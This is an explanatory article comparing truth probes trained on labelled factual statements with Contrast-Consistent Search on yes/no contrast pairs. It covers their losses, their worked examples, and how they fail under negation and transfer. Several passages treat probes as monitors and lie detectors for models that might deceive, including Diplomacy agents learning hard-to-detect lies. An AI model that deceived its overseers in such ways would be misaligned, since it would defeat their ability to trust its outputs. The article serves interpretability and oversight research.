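# Truth probes trained on factual statements and on yes/no questions: how the task changes what a probe finds

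## Truth probes and the two tasks they are trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state, recorded while the model processes a text, to predict whether the text is true. Researchers want such probes because the internal state may hold the right answer even when the model's written output is wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to produce text that human raters score highly may make errors the raters cannot detect.

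Most truth probes are trained on factual statements that people have labeled true or false. The best-known alternative, Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is trained on yes/no questions, each paired with both possible answers, and uses no truth labels. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods find the same thing inside a model. The question is hard to settle partly because the methods differ in both their task and their use of labels.

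### What a probe reads and how to read its score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through layers, each of which computes new vectors from the output of the layer before. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

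A probe usually reads the final token. In models that generate text from left to right, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice. They gave a model the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. For a question with an answer attached, the final token is typically the answer word, so the two tasks differ in the kind of token the probe reads. This difference can matter. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by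 that word, such as "China", whether or not the statement was true.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the products. The weights form a vector *w*, and the score *w·h* measures how far *h* lies along the direction of *w*, called the truth direction. Texts that score above a cut-off count as true. The probe is deliberately simple, so that if it can separate true from false, the model must already have done most of the computation needed to distinguish them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested that reasoning by replacing the model's weights in Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training probes on statements about animal classes. Most of these probes barely beat guessing, and the best beat it only slightly, whereas with the original weights every probe separated unseen statements perfectly. The result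 rules out the possibility that the distinction comes from the probe alone. It leaves open whether the model uses that direction for anything, and whether the direction tracks truth or something that usually accompanies truth.

Researchers mostly report a probe's success as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe has found a signal but ranks items backwards. For example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that scored about 0.40 and notes that the same direction with its sign reversed would score 0.596. Poulis and colleagues found AUROC close to 0 in early layers when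 they moved a probe from affirmative to negated statements, which means the probe ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

Accuracy is the share of items on the right side of the cut-off, so unlike AUROC, it depends on where the cut-off is. A probe can rank every item in a new dataset correctly and still have poor accuracy if all the scores have shifted to one side of the cut-off.

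Transfer means applying a probe, unchanged, to a dataset or task it was not trained on. Interpreting a transfer score requires a floor and a ceiling. The natural ceiling is the score of a probe trained with labels on the target data. For the floor, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a classifier that sees only the wording of the texts, is trained on the same source data as the probe, and is applied unchanged to the same target data. In one test on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, this classifier's accuracy was 0.50, while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99, so shared wording cannot explain the probes' success there. The criterion for success also matters. Bao and colleagues say that a probe generalizes whenever its AUROC exceeds 0.5, a standard that a barely useful probe can meet.

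### One fact in five forms

The plainest way to write the fact that Paris is in France is as a statement, "The city of Paris is in France." A statement is true if the world is as it describes, so this one is true and its negation, "The city of Paris is not in France.", is false. The two statements differ in polarity, which is whether a sentence affirms or denies.

Negated statements help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks how probable the text is. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the probability the model assigned to it across their affirmative city statements, and −0.63 across the negated ones. A probe that only tracked probable text would therefore do very well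 on the affirmative set and worse than guessing on the negated one.

The same fact can appear as a question with an answer, such as "Is the city of Paris in France? Yes". A question has no truth value, so "true" here means that the attached answer is right. Replacing "Yes" with "No" makes the text false. The two versions form a contrast pair because they differ only in the answer and exactly one of them is true. A true text can also end in "No", as in "Is the city of Paris in Australia? No". In CCS, the researcher writes both versions, and the model never has to choose between them.

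Finally, the model can produce the text. For example, it generates "France" when asked which country Paris is in, and the label records whether that answer is right. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each question in a subset of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. About 55% were correct.

The labels on the statement, its negation and both halves of the contrast pair do not depend on the model. They describe a property of the input text, called input truth. The label on a generated answer describes how well a particular model did, which is called output correctness. Poulis and colleagues treat research on the two properties as parallel lines of work and place their own under input truth.

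Computer code gives a clear example of how the correctness of a model's input can differ from the correctness of its output. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) showed a model a programming problem with a candidate solution and asked whether the solution was correct. From the activation just before the model answered, they tried to predict whether the program was correct and, separately, whether the model's verdict was correct. If the model rejects a faulty program, the verdict is right and the program is wrong. The two labels agree on every program the model accepts and are opposite on every program it rejects, so a probe that predicted one label perfectly would get the other wrong for every rejected program. Similarly, in the Paris example, a model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia." and replies that this is false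 has given a correct output about a false input.

The distinction is harder to see when the text is a question followed by "Yes". A researcher may have attached the word, or the model may have generated it, and if the tokens are the same, so are the activations. The difference lies in the texts the probe learns from. Contrast pairs supply one true and one false text for every question, easy or hard. A model's own mistakes are concentrated on questions that are hard for it, so a probe can predict them partly by recognizing difficulty. Campos and colleagues found that their predictors of program correctness carried over to new benchmarks largely because they recognized difficulty, and were much less able to rank several solutions to one problem. Length and confidence are even simpler cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that long solutions and those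 a model writes with low confidence are wrong more often, and therefore examines what the activations add to these signals.

A probe can also disagree with a model's output when the model isn't lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined such disagreements and attributed only a small number to deception. Most seemed to arise because the probe and the output drew on different pathways through the model.

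### Two definitions of truth

Researchers also disagree about which of these texts can be true. In an appendix on scope, Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to the factuality of declarative statements. They exclude correct question answering, which they say some of Burns and colleagues' prompts involve, and say that "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also exclude dishonest expressions of opinion, and compliance, as when a model told to answer incorrectly replies that Paris is in Egypt. Among the remaining statements, they do not try to separate what is true from what is uncontroversial or widely believed.

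Bao and colleagues define truthfulness more broadly. They count a statement, or a question together with its answer, as truthful if it agrees either with facts about the world or with a source given in the context. They share the concern about belief, and think probes likely capture an overlap between what people widely accept and what is objectively true.

How to interpret a failed transfer depends on the definition used. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities does badly on answers to questions. The probe has missed part of what it was meant to detect if we use the wider definition, but under the narrower one it may work exactly as intended, and the test measured something else.

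In practice, the yes/no task of Burns and colleagues is even broader. Their ten datasets include film reviews to classify as positive or negative and news items to sort by topic, which they recast as questions with two possible answers. A text counts as "true" if its attached answer matches the dataset's label. These texts differ from statements about the locations of cities in subject matter as well as grammar.

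### Labels and tasks

Bao and colleagues list earlier linear probes and observe that CCS is unsupervised and targets yes/no questions, while the other methods on their list are supervised and target factual statements. Researchers have also used supervised probes on yes/no questions and unsupervised probes on factual statements, though less often.

| | Statements | Questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
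| Truth labels | Logistic regression and mass-mean probes on true and false statements (Marks and Tegmark) | Logistic regression on contrast pairs with known answers (Burns and colleagues); probes trained on multiple-choice questions with marked answers (Bao and colleagues) |
| No truth labels | CCS on statements paired with their opposites (Marks and Tegmark) | CCS on questions answered both ways (Burns and colleagues) |

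Logistic regression is a standard way of fitting weights to labels. A mass-mean probe's direction is the average activation of true texts minus that of false ones. CCS works for either task because it needs only two texts that cannot both be true, and Burns and colleagues say that their set-up extends easily to statements.

Suppose that someone compares only the upper left corner with the lower right, and that on some common test the labelled statement probe reaches 95% accuracy while CCS trained on questions reaches 75%. (The figures are invented.) The 20-point gap could come from the change of task, the missing labels, or both, and this comparison can't separate them. A labelled probe trained on questions would help. If it also reached 95%, the missing labels would account for the whole gap, and if it reached 75%, the task would. Any value in between would split the gap. However, labels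 might matter more on questions than on statements, so using CCS trained on statements as the intermediate step could split the gap differently. Checking this requires results for all four cells under the same conditions. The same reasoning applies when researchers compare the probes' directions instead of their accuracy.

Differences between probes from different papers could come from the model or the layer rather than the labels or the task. Burns and colleagues worked with six models, including T5 and GPT-J, and by default used activations from the last layer. Marks and Tegmark worked with the LLaMA-2 family and used a layer nearer the middle.

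The question matters in practice because people can supply labels only where they can check the answers. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when its output may not show it, focuses on questions that human evaluators cannot verify. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. Such agents might learn to deceive in ways that are hard to detect and still represent internally whether they are lying. Campos and colleagues report that developers already deploy probes as first-stage monitors, since a probe reuses activations the model computes anyway. The researchers expect that a predictor fitted on one benchmark or programming language will be applied to other projects and languages.

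Training a probe on easy statements and then applying it to a model's answers to hard questions changes both the task and the difficulty, and nobody can score the results. CCS can train a probe directly on the hard questions, but it rewards consistency between paired answers, which does not guarantee that the feature it finds is truth.

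## How supervised and unsupervised probes are trained

### Labelled statements and their activations

Training a supervised truth probe requires statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark generated most of theirs from templates. For each large city on a list, they wrote one sentence naming the right country and one naming a wrong country. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that sentences ending in "China", for example, were not true more often than the rest. Otherwise, a probe could have done well by recognizing the country. They also chose easy facts, because a probe's failure on a fact the model never learned reveals little about how the model represents truth.

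The researcher then runs the model on each statement and records one activation, usually at the final token. Researchers choose the layer in different ways. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B, the last layer at which their swapping experiment showed activations at the end of the statement influencing the model's verdict. Others train a probe at every layer and compare their accuracy. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaked in the middle layers for all models and datasets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a single layer for all its probes, the one at which CCS did best on a set of maths problems. That layer may not be the best one for the supervised probes.

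Many researchers also subtract the dataset's average activation from every activation. If half the statements are true and half are false, the two groups then lie on opposite sides of zero on average, so the probe can use zero as its cut-off. Poulis and colleagues train on 70% of each dataset and test on the other 30%.

### Logistic regression and the mass-mean direction

Logistic regression uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to turn the score *w·h* into a probability *p* that the statement is true. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0. The penalty is −log *p* for a true statement and −log(1 − *p*) for a false one. A statement with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88, so its penalty is 0.13 if it is true and 2.13 if it is false. Confident mistakes therefore receive large penalties. Training changes the weights in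 small steps to reduce the average penalty.

An activation may contain thousands of numbers, and a dataset may have only a few hundred statements, so many weight vectors can fit the labels perfectly. Researchers usually penalise large weights, which favours some of these vectors over others. They also prepare the activations in different ways. Poulis and colleagues only centre them, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also rescales each dimension to the same variance. Two logistic regression probes can therefore differ even when they are trained on the same data and labels.

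The mass-mean direction needs no such choices. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe scores a new activation as θ·*h*, and a common cut-off is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this probe to check a logistic regression probe for medical questions, because the first probe has no learned weights and no penalty on large weights.

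### Why logistic regression can tilt away from truth

Logistic regression fits weights that separate examples by label, but these weights may not point in the direction along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark describe how this can happen when another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction.

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers. Truth affects only the first number, adding 1 if a statement is true and subtracting 1 if it is false. Statements about famous cities add 2 to both numbers, and statements about obscure cities subtract 2 from both. Famous cities are equally common in true and false statements.

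| | Famous city | Obscure city |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False statement | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The truth direction is (1, 0), since changing a statement's truth value changes only the first number. A probe along this direction ignores the second number. It scores the true statements 3 and −1 and the false ones 1 and −3, so half of them fall on the wrong side of zero. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of fame, so all the true statements score 1 and all the false ones score −1. The weights for this score are (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the truth direction. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches this solution, because when it can separate the two groups completely, it converges on the boundary with the widest gap between them.

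The mass-mean probe, by contrast, points exactly along the truth direction. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Fame cancels because it is equally common in both groups. However, the probe still gets half the statements wrong.

Marks and Tegmark correct for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies within the true and false groups and how the numbers vary together. The corrected probe uses Σ⁻¹θ as its weights, which reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to both numbers in the example, Σ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The corrected weights are then proportional to (5, −4), close to the (1, −1) of logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree exactly,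 given unlimited data, if the true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance. They use the corrected probe only for new statements from the dataset it was trained on, and the plain mean difference for other datasets, where fame or its equivalent may vary differently.

The mean difference has its own weakness, because it reflects any other feature that is more common in one group than the other. If three quarters of the true statements in the example were about famous cities and only one quarter of the false ones were, the mass-mean direction would be (4, 2), which tilts towards fame.

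Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, say the two methods target different kinds of direction. One is the direction that best separates true texts from false ones. The other is the direction in which an activation must move for the model to treat a false text as true. The two are the same only if no other feature's direction overlaps with truth's.

Marks and Tegmark tested the difference by shifting activations along each probe's direction and measuring how the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdicts changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged a false statement as confidently true as a true one, or the reverse. They trained the probes on city statements and tested them on Spanish vocabulary statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for making false statements seem true and 0.19 for the reverse, compared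 with 0.77 and 0.90 for the mass-mean direction. All the probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally accurately. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for mass-mean.

A large effect doesn't establish that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mass-mean direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The resulting probe classified true and false statements poorly overall, yet its direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B, which they could not fully explain.

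An accurate probe's direction also doesn't show which parts of the activation the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of learned features and studied a truth probe trained on statements. Removing features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's own answer changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%.

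Researchers may therefore choose a probe according to its purpose. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain mean difference to trace how a model computes a concept, and uses the corrected version only to measure accuracy.

### How CCS builds and normalizes contrast pairs

All of these methods need labels. Computing the mass-mean direction, for example, requires knowing which activations to put in which average. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

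CCS therefore starts from contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues write x⁺ for the text that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ for the text that ends in "No", whichever answer is correct. The two answers can also be other opposites, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. For statements, Marks and Tegmark use pairs of opposites, while *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) appends "Yes." or "No." to the same statement, as in "Cats are mammals. Yes."

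The researcher records the final token's activation for each text, written φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The activations within a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one answer is right and the other is wrong. A probe can therefore satisfy CCS using the answer word alone. If it gave every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, it would be perfectly confident and consistent without tracking truth.

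Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Here μ⁺ is the average over texts ending in "Yes", whereas in the mass-mean formula it was the average over true texts. After the subtraction, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts both average zero, so their averages are equal along every direction. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but consider this less essential.

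Normalization can remove information about truth along with the answer word if one answer is right much more often than the other. If "Yes" is always right, every "Yes" activation includes whatever the model adds for a right answer, and subtracting the average removes it. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their datasets, which requires labels. Canavan and colleagues point out that in practice the balance may be unknown. Most of the code available for training a detector of malicious code, for instance, is likely to be harmless.

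### What the two losses reward

CCS maps each normalized activation to a probability with the same kind of formula as logistic regression:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b).

Here θ is the direction and b is a single number that shifts all the scores. Training adjusts both to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

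CCS needs both a consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and a confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of them is 0. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the total is 0.10.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
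|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The sum of the consistency and confidence losses is low only when the probe assigns the two answers confident and opposite values. A probe trained on the consistency loss alone could output 0.5 for everything, and one trained on the confidence loss alone could label both answers false every time.

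Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss does more than rule out the solution in which every probability is 0.5. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each loss alone, using five datasets on which full CCS did well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. Accuracy with only the consistency loss stayed low even when they changed the training to rule out the 0.5 solution.

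They explain that a probe can be consistent simply because the activations barely vary along its direction. Every text then scores near zero, so every probability is near 0.5 and each pair adds up to about 1. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with large variation. This usually helps, because the two texts in a pair are nearly identical and the difference between right and wrong answers may account for much of the remaining variation. But if another feature varies more, the same loss steers the probe towards that feature.

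Burns and colleagues start the training from ten random directions and keep the result with the lowest loss, which they can do without labels.

### From two scores to one answer

After training, CCS has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". One is p(x⁺), and the other is 1 − p(x⁻). CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))].

In the example, this gives ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75, so the prediction is "Yes".

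Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) simplify this rule in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid function is increasing, this happens exactly when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. The constant b cancels, and so does anything the two activations have in common.

CCS has an easier prediction to make than a statement probe in one respect, because it only has to rank two versions of the same question, while a statement probe must place a single text on the correct side of a fixed cut-off. Fry and colleagues show a case in which CCS's cut-off of 0.5 does not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones. They also advise against reading CCS's outputs as probabilities. In one model, the outputs looked far more confident at a layer where accuracy was 52% than at one where it was 98%.

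The remaining problem is the sign of the direction. Reversing θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then has 0.1 and 0.9, with the same total loss of 0.01, but the predicted answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Nothing in the loss identifies the correct version. (For inconsistent pairs, the reversal can change the loss slightly, because the confidence loss rewards only probabilities near 0. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric version without this quirk. The difference has nothing to do with which answer is right.)

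Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on each test set with both signs and reported the higher figure. Canavan and colleagues similarly chose the sign with the higher AUROC. Both procedures use labels, but only to choose between the two signs. As a result, CCS can never score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the two CCS groups is the true one. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that CCS puts the joined statement in is the false group. They propose this only in principle, and it requires a model that handles "and" correctly.

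### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS in 2022 on six language models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, which reads the input. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 also have a decoder, which generates the output. GPT-J has only a decoder, like the models Marks and Tegmark used for statements.

In most of the ten datasets, the model can work out the answer from a passage in the prompt, whereas judging the statement "The city of Paris is in France." requires it to recall a fact. Besides the reviews (IMDB and Amazon) and the passages to sort by topic (AG News and DBpedia), the datasets include RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, and QNLI, which asks whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. COPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and Story Cloze asks for the likelier ending of a story. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Only BoolQ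 consists of questions originally written to have a yes/no answer.

The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 for COPA, wrote each one in about nine ways, and trained on 60% of the examples. They compared CCS with a zero-shot method and a supervised method. The zero-shot method picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, with a cut-off adjusted so that each answer is chosen half the time. The supervised method is logistic regression, trained on the same normalized activations with their labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

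| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the zero-shot method by four percentage points on average, mostly because of a large gain on T5, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. It was 12.5 points less accurate than logistic regression. Both methods used the same task, examples and model, so the change from statements to questions cannot explain this gap. CCS's lack of labels probably explains most of it, but logistic regression also had the advantage of being able to give the "Yes" and "No" activations separate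 weights.

Fry and colleagues removed that advantage by training supervised probes of the same form as CCS on five datasets and three models. The supervised probes were still more accurate, averaging 87% compared with 71% for CCS. Random directions averaged 64%, helped by the choice of sign. The supervised probes also found different directions from CCS. Cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.78 between CCS probes with different random starts, but only 0.36 between supervised and CCS probes. Labels can therefore change a probe's direction even when the task stays the same.

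The form of the loss seems to matter less than the pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried using the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, which scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS. The choice of dataset matters a good deal. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS on Llama-2-7b averaged 99% on city statements and 93% on Amazon reviews, but only 54% on RTE.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS could find right answers when a model's outputs were wrong. They began each prompt with absurd answers, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

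This evidence is limited, partly because UnifiedQA was the only model whose zero-shot accuracy dropped substantially. Putting correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of falsehoods. CCS also kept its accuracy only when it used the encoder's activations. With the decoder's, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The test shows that activations can hold an answer that has become harder to get from the output, but it did not test a lying model.

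A test on DeBERTa supports the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues placed the answer word in the middle of an Amazon review prompt, so the model's prediction for the final token should contain little information about the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the model's outputs.

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. The transferred probes were often about as accurate as probes trained on the target dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Since the answer words differed between datasets, the probes could not have relied on a preference for "Yes" or "positive". They concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task.

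Two features of the test made transfer easier. The researchers normalized the activations separately for each dataset, which used unlabelled examples from the target dataset and removed any overall shift between datasets. They also scored each test set with whichever sign worked better, so a probe that ranked right and wrong answers backwards on a new dataset would have counted as a success. The tests covered very different kinds of questions, but none measured transfer to plain factual statements.

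## Why the training task can change the direction a probe finds

A probe can use any feature that separates right texts from wrong ones in its training data. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier can succeed by recognizing the ground, but it will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Factual statements and yes/no questions allow different shortcuts, so probes trained on the two tasks may find different directions even if the model represents truth the same way in both.

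### Truth, association and agreement

In a dataset of affirmative statements about cities, every true statement pairs a city with its country and every false one pairs a city with a different country. A probe could label all of them correctly by detecting whether the two names belong together, a feature that Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Adding topics doesn't necessarily help separate truth from association, because a Spanish word and its translation also belong together, as do an element and its chemical symbol. Adding negated statements does help, because "not" reverses a statement's truth without changing the association.

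In a yes/no question, the fact asked about plays the same role as the association. After reading "Is the city of Paris in France?", a model may already represent that it is. But both texts in the contrast pair contain the same question, so this information is the same in both and can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The answer word alone can't either, since "Yes" is right for some questions and "No" for others. An answer is right when it agrees with the fact. It is wrong when either the statement asked about is true or the answer is "Yes", but not both, a condition logicians call exclusive or (XOR). The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes truth in contrast pairs as "fundamentally an XOR".

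A linear probe can't compute whether an answer agrees with the fact using only the truth of the fact and the answer word. Let *f* be +1 if the fact holds and −1 if it doesn't, and let *s* be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The probe's score is w₁*f* + w₂*s* + c, which must be positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The two kinds of right answer score w₁ + w₂ + c and −w₁ − w₂ + c, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two kinds of wrong answer score w₁ − w₂ + c and −w₁ + w₂ + c, so their sum, also 2c, must be negative, which is a contradiction.

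If a linear probe separates right answers from wrong ones, the model must already have combined the question and the answer. The same holds for a dataset that mixes affirmative and negated statements. It does not hold for affirmative statements alone, because *s* never changes and the probe only needs to read *f*.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. Let *t* be +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be the polarity of a statement, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Suppose the model's activations have two coordinates:

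(a·*t*, b·*t*·*s*).

The truth coordinate, a·*t*, records whether the text is true. The fact coordinate, b·*t*·*s*, records whether the city really is in the country named, whether or not the sentence is negated. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France." has *t* = −1 and *s* = −1, so *t*·*s* = +1, the same as for the affirmative version. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that the fact coordinate varies more than the truth coordinate.

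For the affirmative statements, activations average (1, 2) when the statement is true and (−1, −2) when it is false. A mass-mean probe trained on these statements has the direction (2, 4). If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the direction is (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
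|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative probe is right about every statement of the kind it was trained on and wrong about every negated one. The model still represents the truth of negated statements, since the truth coordinate is present in all four rows. The probe gets them wrong because its direction includes a larger share of the fact coordinate, which nothing in the training data penalized.

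When *s* stands for the answer word instead, the fact coordinate is the same for both members of a contrast pair. For the question about France, it is 2 whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". A CCS probe that used only this coordinate, with a weight of 1, would give both answers a probability of 0.88. These add up to 1.76, so the consistency loss is 0.58. A probe that used only the truth coordinate, with a weight of 2, would give 0.88 to the right answer and 0.12 to the wrong one, so its consistency loss would be zero. The consistency loss therefore rules out the fact coordinate, which misled the affirmative probe.

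A probe can also find properties other than truth. Let *g* be any other property of the question, such as +1 if the city is in Europe and −1 if it isn't, and add a third coordinate, d·*g*·*s*. For a question about Paris, this region coordinate is d when the answer is "Yes" and −d when it is "No". Because the two values are always opposite, a probe that uses this coordinate is perfectly consistent. If d = 3 and each probe has a weight of 1, the confidence loss is 0.002 for the region coordinate and 0.07 for the truth coordinate. Larger weights would bring both losses close to zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor truth. Normalization doesn't remove the region coordinate, because it varies within the "Yes" texts and within the "No" texts. Researchers have proved a version of this result for arbitrary features of questions.

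With labels, the region coordinate cancels out of the mass-mean direction, like fame in the earlier example, as long as "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often for cities in Europe and for cities elsewhere. Contrast pairs alone don't remove this coordinate, but they do rule out a feature that records only the fact, with or without labels.

### What happened when researchers tested negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a type of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier in 2023. These probes are small neural networks with several layers, so they can combine features in ways a linear probe can't. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, capitals and inventions. They then tested them on statements about scientific facts and companies, which they had left out of training, and on negated versions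 of some of the training statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three layers near the end of the model's 60.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results on negation are worse than guessing. The probes had picked up something that carried over from animals to scientific facts but tended to reverse when the sentence contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that it may be a property such as "true and contains no negation". But a probe that tracked this property would label every negated statement false, which would give accuracy near 50%. A probe that tracked association would get negated statements backwards, which fits the results below 40% better.

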